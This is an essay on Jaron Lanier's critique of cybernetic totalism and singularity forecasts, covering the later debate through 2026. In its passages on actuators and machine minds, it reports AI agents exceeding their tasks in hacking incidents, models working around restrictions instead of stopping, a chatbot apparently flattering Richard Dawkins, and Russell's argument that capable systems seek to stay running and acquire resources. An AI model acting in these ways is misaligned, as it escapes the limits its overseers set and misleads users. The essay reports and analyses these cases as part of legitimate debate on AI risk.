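# Jaron Lanier's critique of "cybernetic totalism" and faith in the singularity

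## What Lanier means by cybernetic totalism

Jaron Lanier is an American computer scientist, musician and writer who helped to create virtual reality and now works at Microsoft. Since the 1990s he has also been one of the computer industry's best-known insider critics. He argues that many technologists hold a view of computers that works like a religion. In this view, people are a kind of information, machines can be a kind of mind, and machines will soon overtake people. In 2000 he named this view "cybernetic totalism". His later campaigns against treating AI as a being, and for paying people for the data that digital services use, grew out of this critique.

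Lanier works in technology and is not hostile to it. Harvey Blume recounts in The American Prospect that Lanier coined the term "virtual reality" in his twenties and founded VPL, the first company that tried to build it. By 2000 he was lead scientist of the National Tele-Immersion Initiative, a project to let people in different places meet as if in one room.

Lanier's *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) appeared as the dot-com boom was ending. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had recently published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which forecast machines that would match and then pass human intelligence. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, took such forecasts seriously and wrote in *Wired* in April 2000 that they frightened him. Lanier thought the forecasts were wrong. He made his case on Edge, the website of the literary agent John Brockman, where invited thinkers replied to essays under the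 name of the Reality Club.

The essay is older than the date on one Edge page, 10 November 2000. *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001) cites a comment on it by the roboticist Rodney Brooks from 25 September. On 29 September, Dan Fabulich (2000) went through it point by point in *Re: Lanier's losing his edge?*, posted to an email list for extropians, enthusiasts for remaking human life through technology.

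### The six beliefs

Lanier offers what he calls a partial list. In plain words, the cybernetic totalist believes that:

1. Patterns of information, of the kind computers process, are the best and final way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience either does not exist or is a side effect that does not matter.
4. Darwin's account of evolution, or something like it, is the single best account of all creativity and culture.
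5. Moore's Law, the tendency of computing power per dollar to double every one to two years, will make computers better in kind as well as faster.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, so that life and matter become as changeable as software. Computers will then overwhelm people, perhaps around 2020, and human life afterwards will be impossible or unrecognisable.

The beliefs support one another. If people are patterns and experience adds nothing, then a machine could in principle do whatever a person does. Lanier sees no evidence that humans can write the software for such a machine, but under belief 4 the software could evolve by itself, and under belief 5 it would do so quickly. Lanier writes that the forecasts of Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler follow "directly and, it would seem, inevitably" from a worldview that Richard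 Dawkins and Daniel Dennett had stated most clearly.

"Inevitably" is too strong, because a person can accept the first four beliefs and still expect good software to remain very hard to write. Lanier himself thinks the reasoning fails here, because the prophets have confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones. He asks readers to judge this objection separately from his "admittedly provocative" views on the first five beliefs. This request is reasonable, since someone who thinks that people are machines may well share his doubts about the timetable, but it is a little hard to grant because he also uses the contrast between ideal and real computers against belief 1.

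The word "cybernetic" comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who used it for the study of feedback and control. Lanier explains it as a metaphor that links steering a ship to a device such as a thermostat, and he admires it. He objects to going from a great metaphor to the only metaphor, which he likens to going from humble science to dogmatic religion. He is not quite consistent about Wiener, though, because later in the essay he lists him, with Claude Shannon and Alan Turing, among the people who first put belief 1 into words.

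The manifesto is "half" of one because it contains only the attack. The missing half would have described the digital culture Lanier likes, which he thought was already flourishing, mostly without help from the technical elite.

### Information as the master key

Lanier understands the appeal of belief 1 because he has felt it. He recalls that people working on early computer graphics in the 1970s felt they had created all possible images at once, since any picture would be a reshuffling of bits they already controlled. The problem is that individual pictures then stop mattering. He sees the same problem in talk of "memes", ideas that supposedly compete for room in human brains somewhat as viruses do. Anyone who has explained all culture as a contest of memes can feel excused from learning about any particular culture.

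Lanier calls this "campus imperialism," in which one academic discipline claims that its viewpoint contains all the others. He writes that physicists had the upper hand for much of the twentieth century, and that postmodern scholars in the humanities later tried to take it. He argues that technologists are bound to win because they change the things everyone lives with. This tempts them to mistake their great influence over reality for a better understanding of it than other people have.

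Lanier bases one argument on engineering. Real computers break for reasons that people cannot always trace, and they are hard to improve, partly because so much already depends on old design decisions, a problem he calls lock-in. He argues that if engineers cannot even build computers that conform to the cybernetic model, the model cannot be the one favoured account of everything else.

It is not a strong argument as it stands. Real bridges also depart from the textbook, but mechanics is still a good way to understand them. George Dyson, a historian of technology, drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts in a Reality Club reply, which is quoted at length in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices* (McCarty, 2000). John von Neumann had worked out in the 1950s how to get reliable organisms from unreliable components. On Dyson's view, bad code is pushing computing towards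 the fault-tolerant methods that succeeded in molecular biology, and so is bringing the digital world to life.

In his other, more philosophical argument, Lanier doubts that anyone can establish what a computer does, or even that it is a computer, without a cultural context. A Martian might not be able to tell a Macintosh from a space heater, since both draw current and give off heat. By this argument, the Macintosh is a computer only because there are people who can read its screen. If that is right, information is a poor candidate for the basis of reality, because something counts as information only to someone who can interpret it.

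Fabulich replied that cultures exist within the laws of physics, and that a powerful enough computer could simulate those laws, perhaps with the help of a random number generator. This may well be true, but Belief 1 is about the best way to understand things, not whether they can be simulated. Someone could simulate every particle at a wedding without knowing that it was a wedding. Lanier's Martian example doesn't rule out simulation, but it is a strong objection to the word "best" in Belief 1.

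### Evolution and the wheel

Lanier objects to belief 4 because it uses Darwin as a substitute for understanding. He says he is not a creationist and accepts that nature needed only evolution to produce people. But evolution is the nearest thing anyone has to an algorithm for creativity, so people who do not know how to program an intelligent machine can hope that one will evolve. He notes that by 2000, researchers had spent over a decade trying to evolve software and had some impressive isolated results, but nothing that improved software in general.

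He also doubts that evolution explains how people think. He considers it brilliant at optimising but stupid at strategising. Because evolution works through small changes that must each survive, it can refine a working design but has great difficulty passing through worse designs to reach a much better one. Mathematicians call this getting stuck in a local minimum. Lanier's example is the wheel, which people invented. Evolution produced feet, fins and claws but never a wheel, although plenty of animals live where wheels would help. He therefore suggests that the brain may do something in rational thought that began in a Darwinian process but that the process cannot explain.

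He puts this as a question, and he concedes a duller possibility, that hands simply had access to different inventions than DNA did.

Kurzweil gave three replies to the wheel example. First, small wheel-like structures exist at the level of proteins, though their main function is not transport. Second, wheels are not much use without roads. Third, evolution produced a species that makes both, so it indirectly made a great many wheels. The first two replies weaken the example. The third is weaker than it seems, because Lanier already accepts that evolution produced the inventors. He wants to know what inventors do when they invent, and whether "variation and selection" describes it well.

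Kurzweil does not rely on that description either. He agrees that anyone who simply set up a huge evolutionary program and waited for intelligence would get stuck in a local minimum, and he hopes instead to copy the brain's methods. Fabulich also thought evolution was a poor approach to most problems. Even the people Lanier was attacking gave little support to the strongest form of belief 4.

### Who holds all six?

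Lanier himself says his opponents are not a unified group, and he wonders what Dawkins and Dennett think of the coming upheaval. The replies partly answer his question.

Dennett fits the early part of the list well. Lanier remembers debates in which Dennett called humans specialised computers and described experience as a kind of illusion. Blume calls Dennett the closest thing the movement has to a Marx because of *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, in which Dennett argues that evolution and software both build intelligence out of mindless routines. But Dennett did not believe in the upheaval. *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI* (Du Pasquier, 2002) reports that his Reality Club reply dismissed the hope of early physical immortality through cell repair as a foolish fantasy. In a later interview, excerpted in Afflictor's *He Argues Humans Have Always Been Largely Robotic*, Dennett accepted superintelligence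 as a logical possibility but called it a "pernicious fantasy".

Kurzweil, by contrast, expects the upheaval, though decades later than 2020, and is more hopeful about it. Yet he rejects the label and sides with Lanier on belief 3. He writes that science cannot measure subjective experience from outside, but that consciousness is still the most important question about what exists, and that a world nobody experienced might as well not exist.

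The two men the essay most readily brings to mind each reject at least one of the six beliefs. Fabulich, who is less famous, is the best match. He was "nodding to most of these", with two qualifications: experience might exist and still be unimportant, and belief 5 would come true only once computers held minds equal to human ones. Fehlinger (2000), in *A harrumph at the Singularity*, recognised the list at once as a "familiar complex of ideas". Anders Sandberg (2000), a transhumanist, thought the attack often missed, but in *Re: "Cybernetic Totalism?"* he admitted that a lot of badly thought-out "fluff" had been written on the subject, some of it by him. Lanier had therefore described a real set of beliefs, though the full set was more common on an email list than among eminent people.

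Blume would say that counting beliefs misses the point, because he reads Lanier as objecting above all to the "totalism", the ambition to explain everything with one theory. In his view, the critics preferred to argue about details. The essay offers some support for this reading, since Lanier writes that the greatest crime of Marxism was its claim to be the only path to understanding. Lanier's charge is valid only if someone makes such a claim. Fabulich comes close, as he held that scientists would reject out of hand any supposed discovery that physics is not computable.

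Dennett raised a different difficulty. Lanier seems to want to say both that the totalists are hopelessly wrong, so that their dream is impossible, and that people must refuse to follow them because they might succeed. In the passage that McCarty quotes, Dennett suggested that the best reading lies in between: the totalists are wrong, but if people take them seriously they will create something evil that is not what the totalists dreamed of. This reading fits Lanier's own example of credit-rating software, which leads Americans to borrow money they do not need in order to look good to a simple program. Such a program can do harm without being intelligent, as long as people defer to it.

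### Later disputes over the label

In his book *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), Lanier stretched the term to cover supporters of open culture, the Linux community and the people behind web 2.0, as well as AI researchers. He called them "cybernetic totalists" or "digital Maoists", and admitted that he was generalizing. In his view, they all cared more about the network than about the people in it. That may be a fair complaint, but it can apply to a Linux programmer who holds none of the six beliefs.

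In 2021, E. Glen Weyl, an economist who often writes with Lanier, had a related dispute with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. It began with an earlier essay, *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (Weyl, 2019), which attacked the view that policy should be left to experts trained in formal methods. Weyl found that view among the rationalists, a community devoted to better reasoning that formed around the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

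Alexander replied in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* (2021) that "technocracy" conflated at least five separate questions, including whether planners work from the top down, whether they follow a fixed rule or their own judgment, and whether they consult the people affected. Conflating these questions lets a critic blame one kind of planner for another kind's failures. Alexander pointed out that Weyl was using Brasília against people who believe in controlled trials, even though its architect never built a control village to compare results. He also defended fixed rules, arguing that a short published algorithm for drawing electoral districts leaves less room for bias than letting politicians draw them.

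In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy* (2021), Weyl conceded that he knew the rationalists less well than he should. But he maintained his main point, that one group uses the word "mechanism" to claim that its own way of reasoning is uniquely unbiased. This is close to a charge of campus imperialism, though Weyl did not use the phrase. He named Wiener, Lanier and Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of the personal computer, as inventors who had shared his worry. In a further exchange with Alexander in the comments, Weyl agreed that it would be good to define the distinction more precisely.

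A post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, *It's like poetry, they rhyme*, tries to identify cybernetic totalists with a points system. A person gets one point for believing in the singularity "or something like it", one for unchecked campus imperialism, and one for spending at least half their time on autonomous machines. They lose a point for spending at least half their time on augmenting human intellect, which was Engelbart's aim. Two points are enough to count as a cybernetic totalist. Kurzweil scores three. Yudkowsky scores zero or one, depending on how harshly one judges his campus imperialism, and Alexander scores less.

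The test is easier to apply than Lanier's list, but it scores people on what they do all day rather than what they think about experience or evolution. Small scoring choices can also change the result. Yudkowsky gets no point for the singularity, although the post describes him as worried that a future AI might annihilate humanity, and Lanier's belief 6 covers machines that destroy people as well as machines that improve them. With that point and a harsh mark on campus imperialism, he would reach two.

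## Whether faster computers lead to a singularity

Beliefs 5 and 6 on Lanier's list are that faster hardware will make computers better in every way, and that computers will then overtake people. Technologists call that moment the singularity. The word comes from mathematics. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity.

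The usual story of the singularity depends on machines that design their own successors. In *What Do You Do When the Techies Are Crazier Than the Luddites?*, an extract from *You Are Not a Gadget*, Lanier retells the version the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used to tell over dinner in the early 1980s. In his version, robots build slightly better copies of themselves, and the copies build better ones in less time, until superintelligent robots suddenly rule the Earth.

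Suppose the first generation of computers takes a year to design the second, and each later generation, being twice as fast, takes half as long as the one before. Any number of generations then fits into two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... never exceeds two. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra speed, every generation takes a year, and there is no intelligence explosion. Much of the argument between Lanier and Kurzweil is about whether the difficulty grows as fast as the speed.

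### Why faster hardware might not be enough

Lanier accepts that hardware improves exponentially. In 2000 he put the doubling time at about a year and a half, and estimated that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years. But he objects that software does not improve along with hardware. He calls this the "Great Shame" of computer science, though he grants that speech recognition and translation had improved.

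Lanier gives the example of indexing the files on his laptop so that he could search them by content. Around 1990, this took about an hour. By 2000, he had a much faster laptop with much more storage, and the indexing took all night.

Part of Lanier's explanation is that many computing jobs grow faster than the data they handle. For example, if a program compares every file with every other file, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of files. A computer 1,000 times faster can therefore handle only about 32 times as many files in the same time, because 32 squared is roughly 1,000. If the number of files also grows 1,000-fold, the job needs a million times as many steps, so a job that took the old computer an hour would take the faster one 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

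The index is not a very good example of this, since a program can list the words in each file without comparing all the files. Lanier instead blames the connections that carried data to and from hard disks, which had not kept up with the disks' growth. That is a real problem, but engineers can fix it. They cannot reduce the computation that a given algorithm needs, though they can sometimes find another algorithm that needs less.

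He puts more weight on the brittleness of software, which "breaks before it bends", so one small incompatibility can stop a large program. Large programs also fill up with old code from different sources, and programmers in a hurry take shortcuts that make the next programmer's work harder. He thinks Moore's Law makes this worse because companies rush out new versions to take advantage of each new generation of chips.

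Lock-in then preserves the mistakes. In *You Are Not a Gadget*, Lanier illustrates this with MIDI, a standard that the synthesizer designer Dave Smith helped create in the early 1980s so electronic instruments could control one another. MIDI represents music as notes that start and stop, much as a keyboard does. This works well for a piano but badly for a singer or saxophonist, who can bend a note in many ways while it sounds. Yet so many instruments and programs came to depend on MIDI that replacing it became impractical.

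Lanier says much the same about UNIX, an operating system from around 1970 in which the user types a command and waits for a result. In an essay excerpted in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, he complains that this design neglects timing, although human thought evolved for continuous interaction with the world, and that "we may never know what might have been."

The programmer Eric Raymond thought the contrast with biology was wrong. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier* (2006), he noted that a single mutation in the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body can have drastic effects. He argued that DNA and digital media both use error-correcting codes, and that both codes can fail. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks living things always fail gradually. It weakens the argument about the singularity less, because Lanier had already suggested in 2000 that nature might have a software crisis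 too. Evolution has always been slow, and he wondered whether any very complex system must be slow to change.

Lanier doubted that machines would redesign themselves because, in every example he knew, the part of a system that could change quickly could not change very much. Germs can soon adapt to a new drug, but they would need a very long time to evolve into owls. Some of his colleagues imagined running a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on an ordinary Linux computer until it grew large enough to have an insight and rewrite its own operating system. Lanier thought they were mistaking the network's ability to change quickly for an ability to make fundamental changes.

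Lanier concludes that Moore's Law will not outrun these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". He also claims, more boldly, that computers will not become semi-autonomous, superintelligent engineers if the previous half century of software is any guide to the next.

### Kurzweil's curves

Lanier also distrusted Kurzweil's graphs. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), written after both men spoke at an event in Atlanta, he asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. Lanier argued that a pessimist could plot Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the then-recent failed Mars missions to "prove" that space exploration was dying out. He did not believe that forecast, but he thought it used the same method as Kurzweil's.

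His other example is dinosaurs, many of which grew larger and larger in a kind of arms race. A "Kurzweilosaurus" might have predicted descendants tall enough to touch the moon, but the race stopped and other races replaced it. Lanier remembered a similar disappointment from his childhood in the 1960s, when civil rights, women's liberation and other movements seemed to be speeding up towards a great moral transformation that did not arrive.

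In his reply, Kurzweil said size was a poor comparison. A bigger animal may or may not do better, but more computing for the same money is always an advantage, so people have a reason to keep looking for it. He also conceded that individual trends end. Each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then very fast, then levelling off. When engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further, they turned to transistors. Kurzweil counted five such technologies in the twentieth century, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth.

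This answers the dinosaur example fairly well for computing hardware, where the record was long and the incentive was strong. It does not show that another S-curve will always follow when one is needed, and it does not address Lanier's main complaint, which was about software.

Kurzweil gave figures for the improvement of software. A speech recognition program that cost $5,000 in 1985 had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, required three hours of training and could not handle continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, required five minutes of training and handled continuous speech much more accurately. He also said that three or four of his programmers could do in a few months what would have taken a dozen or more programmers at least a year 25 years earlier. From such experience, he estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six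 years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year.

These figures support Lanier more than Kurzweil seems to notice. At these rates, software improves 32-fold over 30 years (five doublings of six years each), while hardware improves about a billion-fold (30 doublings of one year each). This is roughly what Lanier had said about software lagging behind hardware.

Kurzweil therefore needed another source for the software of intelligence, and he proposed copying the brain. He expected researchers to have detailed models of its several hundred regions within thirty years. Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing, and his software could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil also argued that the brain showed a complex system need not have a long and brittle program. He estimated that the genome held about 23 million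 bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, and said the brain's connections then organised themselves through chance and experience. He added that neural networks and other self-organising methods could make software more complex without making it brittle.

Kurzweil also corrected the dates that Lanier had attributed to him. He expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware to emulate a human brain by 2020, the software to follow around 2030, and the singularity to come perhaps in 2040 or 2050. He later settled on 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human can, and 2045 for the singularity. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, in 2010 he rated his own forecasts as 86 percent accurate, though some independent estimates were much lower.

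George Dyson was more cheerful than either of them. He hoped that bad code would bring the digital world to life, and in the reply that McCarty quotes, he called crashing Windows and ancient subroutines a "primordial soup".

### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Lanier's bolder conclusion has turned out to be wrong, because computers have become semi-autonomous engineers. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), although a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. AI can also do high-quality original work. That month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

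But this came from training large neural networks on enormous amounts of human writing and other data, not from scanning the brain and copying it region by region, as Kurzweil described. The best point in Kurzweil's reply was that self-organising methods could get round brittleness. He was right, but he presented them as a supplement to the brain project. Dyson was also right about tolerance for faults, since a large neural network can often lose some of its connections and still work. But people designed these networks and paid a great deal to train them; the networks did not emerge from crashing Windows.

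Lanier's cautious conclusion holds up better. He had allowed for unforeseen intellectual achievements, and learning from vast amounts of text looks like one. He still seems surprised by it. In Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026), he describes language models as doing statistics on word order and distance. He asks why natural language lets such a simple method achieve so much, and suggests that there is more going on in language than people realise. Nobody could have trained these models without decades of cheaper computing. So speed did turn into quality, as belief 5 predicts, but only after people had found a method that could use the speed and had collected the data it needed.

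It is harder to say whether the loop in Minsky's story has started. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress.

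One would expect a doubling in speed both early in an intelligence explosion and on the steep part of an S-curve that later flattens. Which of these follows depends on whether improvements become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and we can't tell that from one doubling at one company. Still, AI now contributes substantially to making better AI, whereas in 2000 Lanier saw no evidence that anyone could write the software to begin such a process.

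### The very rich and the end of days

Lanier's own fear in 2000 was about inequality and had little to do with robots. He expected technology to widen the gap between the richest people and everyone else until the difference became biological. The rich might make their children more intelligent, or even become nearly immortal, and by the middle of the century they might hardly belong to the same species as other people.

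Lanier thought that bad software would keep biological engineering expensive, so that only the rich could afford near-immortality. But it would also keep engineered plagues out of the hands of the lone madman whom Bill Joy feared. Lanier concluded that the features of computers that drive people crazy were humanity's best protection.

Kurzweil replied that such technologies quickly become almost free, as information on the web had. Lanier had accepted a version of this when he wrote that immortality would be cheap if information technology got much better. Progress in AI therefore weakens one of his reasons for fearing a separate class of immortals, but by the same argument it makes Joy's cheap biological weapons more likely, because it removes the protection that bad software gave.

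In the extract from his later book *You Are Not a Gadget*, Lanier compares the singularity with the Rapture, when some American evangelicals believe the virtuous will suddenly vanish into heaven before a time of hell on Earth. He argues that just as someone who expects the Rapture soon may lose interest in fixing the problems of this life, someone who expects the singularity soon may stop designing technology to serve people. He adds that the living can never verify either event.

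In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) took the comparison further, arguing that people who had rejected traditional religion were rebuilding it, with an end of days and a supreme being whom everyone should hold in terrified awe. He also saw a priesthood, and compared the people whose unpaid work feeds AI to ancient labourers who built pyramids for a god but in practice served an elite. He said he objected only to the mythology around the algorithms, not to the algorithms themselves.

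Lanier returned to the subject in *Nature* on 17 April 2025, in an essay that his website lists as "The dangerous fantasies driving the quest for super-intelligent AI". It discusses *More Everything Forever*, in which Adam Becker attacks Silicon Valley's hopes of overcoming biology and settling space. According to Science News' *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, Becker considers that future "implausible and morally fraught". By 2026, comparisons with religion had become common. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) compares the investor Marc Andreessen's repeated "we believe" to a creed, and quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, who traces such beliefs to atheists whose lives lacked the meaning that religion used to provide.

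The comparison to prophecy may well explain why the singularity appeals to people and who profits from their belief in it, but it cannot show that the belief is false, because a forecast can resemble a prophecy and still be correct. People can also check parts of this forecast by measuring whether AI speeds up research, even if nobody would be left to confirm the final catastrophe.

Lanier offers a better test when he writes that sane believers differ from fanatics in how carefully they treat differences in timing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, does quite well on it. MIRI's 2014 reply, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*, says that its case does not depend on Moore's Law and that its estimates of when human-level AI will arrive are very uncertain. It cites a survey of leading AI scientists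 whose median answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2024 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. MIRI's writer and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both put more of the probability on later years, and fanatics do not usually argue for later dates than the experts.

### Does it matter what flies the drone?

In *The Myth of AI*, Lanier also makes an argument that does not depend on religion. He imagines that someone invents a cheap assassination drone that anyone can make on a 3-D printer. In one scenario, teenagers or terrorists print large numbers of them and start killing people. In the other, an AI takes over the printers and does the same thing. He asks whether the difference between the two matters.

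Lanier thinks AI makes very little difference to the danger of killer drones. In his view, the danger lies in the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world, which here is the drone. With enough drones, even a random process could do the killing. He concludes that society has to find a way to stop killer drones from spreading, and he suspects that people in technology talk about AI to avoid that uncomfortable political problem.

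MIRI replied that this is like saying humans rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their superior intelligence. Chimpanzees also have hands, but they don't rule the planet. The reply is convincing because both sides in Lanier's example start with the same drones. The example leaves out how they got the drones and whether they could invent something worse once the police had seized the printers.

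Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained on Edge why a capable system might do harm without malice. He said the concern was the ability to make good decisions, where "good" means good at achieving whatever objective the designers wrote down. That objective may leave out things people care about. If a system controls many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in the objective counts against doing so. A system designed only to make deliveries faster might cause any amount of noise and any number of accidents if that saved time. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system will try to stay in operation and acquire resources, since both help with almost any task. On this account, decision-making matters a great deal because it determines what the actuators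 do and how many the system obtains.

Others have since made arguments close to Lanier's. *Trust and Cooperation* (2022) contends that the real threat is "super-power", not superintelligence, because people might put a system well below human intelligence in charge of something enormously dangerous. That is plainly possible and a good reason to control actuators, but it does not make more intelligent systems safe. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that language models only predict, whereas steering the world also takes feedback, memory, actuators and lasting goals. This was a fair description of a chatbot, but it fits the agents of 2026 less well because developers have given them tools, memory and long tasks.

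Reports from 2026 of agents going beyond their tasks are a test of sorts for both sides of the argument. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames that summer's hacking incidents on reckless experiments at OpenAI. He says people took a common type of agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran it with poor containment. Lanier would probably agree, since he wrote in 2000 that machine autonomy was no different from people abdicating responsibility.

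Newport may be right about who was to blame, but the algorithm mattered too. A program that typed at random, like Lanier's random process, would almost certainly never break into anything if given the same internet connection. The agents did harm because they were good at finding ways in. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) likewise found that in most of its cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Limits on actuators are still worth having, but an ordinary internet connection becomes a more dangerous actuator as the software using it becomes more capable.

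## Whether an AI should be regarded as a being

An AI agent could break into a website without feeling anything, so the dangers of such agents don't show whether they are beings. Lanier believes that computers are not conscious, though he says nobody can prove or disprove this. He argues separately that people do better to treat computers as tools anyway, because believing in machine minds is bad for people and for software.

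Most of Lanier's arguments support only the practical advice. Whether they are right doesn't depend on whether any computer is ever conscious.

### Who changed, the machine or the judge?

The practical case starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Alan Turing thought that if a machine could fool the judge, there was good reason to say it could think. In the manifesto, Lanier says that Turing would also have given the machine the moral status of a person, but Turing did not argue for this in his 1950 paper.

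Lanier objects that the Turing test measures only the difference between the person and the machine. That difference can disappear either because the machine has become more like a person or because the person has become more like a machine.

He was already arguing this in the 1990s, when software companies were promoting "agents", programs that would learn users' habits and act for them. His essay "Agents of Alienation" (1995) warned that people would simplify themselves to suit such programs. In a panel discussion at Columbia University, which Bilgrami, Lanier and Sackeim published as *Wetware meets software*, he gave the example of the Newton, Apple's early handheld computer. Its calendar looked for patterns in the owner's life. If you called someone regularly, it began reminding you to call. Lanier said that people then narrowed their lives to match what the calendar could represent.

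He also explained how this holds back the software. When people think of the calendar as a dumb tool, they complain when it fails, which gives the company a reason to fix it. If they think it is smart, they are more likely to defer to it, so the company hears fewer complaints and the calendar stays bad.

By 2000 Lanier's main example was credit-rating software, which he said encouraged needless borrowing. He added that Americans kept trusting the scores during an epidemic of personal bankruptcies, at a time of great prosperity. He concluded that there is "no epistemological difference" between artificial intelligence and putting up with badly designed software.

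But the calendar differs from the credit score. If Lanier is right about the Newton, its owners went along with it because they thought it was clever. A borrower can think the scoring program is idiotic and still take out the loan, because the bank will use the score anyway. Losing faith in AI would not help the borrower much, though it might help if the bank did.

Kurzweil replied that the yearly contest Lanier had mentioned was a "narrow" Turing test, limited to set topics, and that no machine had yet passed the real one. This reply was fair in 2001, but Lanier's objection also applies to the real test.

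There is now some evidence that people adapt to machines in this way. *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic* (Tangermann, 2026) describes research suggesting that customer-service chatbots could be making people act more like chatbots.

In 2000, Lanier named Richard Dawkins as one of the clearest exponents of cybernetic totalism. *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, by the science writer James Gleick, recounts how Dawkins spent hours talking with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and wrote two essays about it in May 2026. Claude told Dawkins that it did not know whether it had an inner life. Dawkins then showed it a novel he was writing, and found its response so sensitive that he told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!"

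Gleick thinks Dawkins has "gone a bit mad", and guesses that Claude flattered him about his novel. Lanier's argument cannot settle whether Dawkins is right about Claude, but it gives a good reason not to rely on Dawkins's impression, since such flattery would probably have lowered his standards for judging Claude.

However, this objection applies only when a machine's intelligence is judged by people's impressions. In 2026 the AI model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The counterexample is correct whether or not people lower their own standards to make the machine seem intelligent. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

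### From news feeds to AI lovers

Lanier's book *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now* (2018) is about companies that change people on purpose, whereas the Newton did so by accident. A social media company watches what each user does, tries out different posts and advertisements, and keeps showing whatever holds the user's attention. It then charges other people for the chance to influence what the user does next. Lanier calls this business BUMMER, short for "Behaviors of Users Modified, and Made into an Empire for Rent". Fear and anger are quick to provoke, so an algorithm that selects posts for the attention they get tends to favor those that provoke fear and anger, even if nobody at the company wants angry users.

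The algorithms don't have to be clever to do this. When Florence Read interviewed him for UnHerd in May 2023, Lanier called them "dumbass-simple". He said they had made people only a little more vain, paranoid and irritable, but that this was enough to change politics. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Creative Process, he connected this to the Turing test, saying that people who let algorithms guide them become "dumb in the way the algorithms want us to."

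However, hardly anyone thinks a news feed is a person, so *Ten Arguments* is mainly a case against a business model. It bears on machine minds only if a program manipulates people better when it seems to be someone, which Lanier thinks is true. He told Read that if companies sell a chatbot as an intelligent companion that people can date and trust, "the chances of something really bad happening increase."

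Lanier developed this worry in "Your A.I. Lover Will Change You", which the New Yorker published in March 2025. In passages quoted in NextDraft's *Can't AI Me Love*, he argues that if AI lovers become even slightly normal, they will change the lives of people who never use one. He thinks that no one planned this and that the engineers were mostly solving practical problems. He blames "amnesia and myopia" more than ill intent.

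Sherry Turkle, who has written a book on intimacy with machines, says in an interview with Hayes (2026), *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, that people start to judge human company by what a chatbot can deliver. A chatbot is always available and never needs comforting in return, so an ordinary friend may begin to seem disappointing by comparison. In the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Our Chatbot Friends and Lovers* (2026), Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab considers it dangerous for chatbots never to push back.

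Lanier repeated his warning in the autumn of 2026. On 2 November, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *傑倫·拉尼爾警告* ("Jaron Lanier warns", 2026) that he questioned the idea of chatbots as a new species and thought AI companies were repeating the mistakes of social media. He used the phrase "addicted to addiction" and called for non-addictive chatbots. *What if AI systems weren’t chatbots?* (2026) goes further and recommends more AI that does not converse, arguing that chatbots give users an illusion of control.

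Social media is a good comparison for incentives, though it depends on who pays. A company that sells advertising inside a chatbot has the motive Lanier described in 2018. A company that charges a subscription has less reason to sell advertisers access to its users, but it still wants them to keep coming back.

The harm is harder to establish. Even if people with AI companions were lonelier than other people, that alone would not show that the chatbots caused their loneliness, because lonely people may turn to chatbots for company. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time and see whether they grew lonelier as they used a chatbot more.

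Such research may depend on the companies' cooperation. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) recalls that social media companies began giving outside researchers access to internal data around 2017, when Belli co-founded Twitter's team for machine learning ethics. No law guaranteed that access, so the companies could withdraw it at any time.

### The circle of empathy

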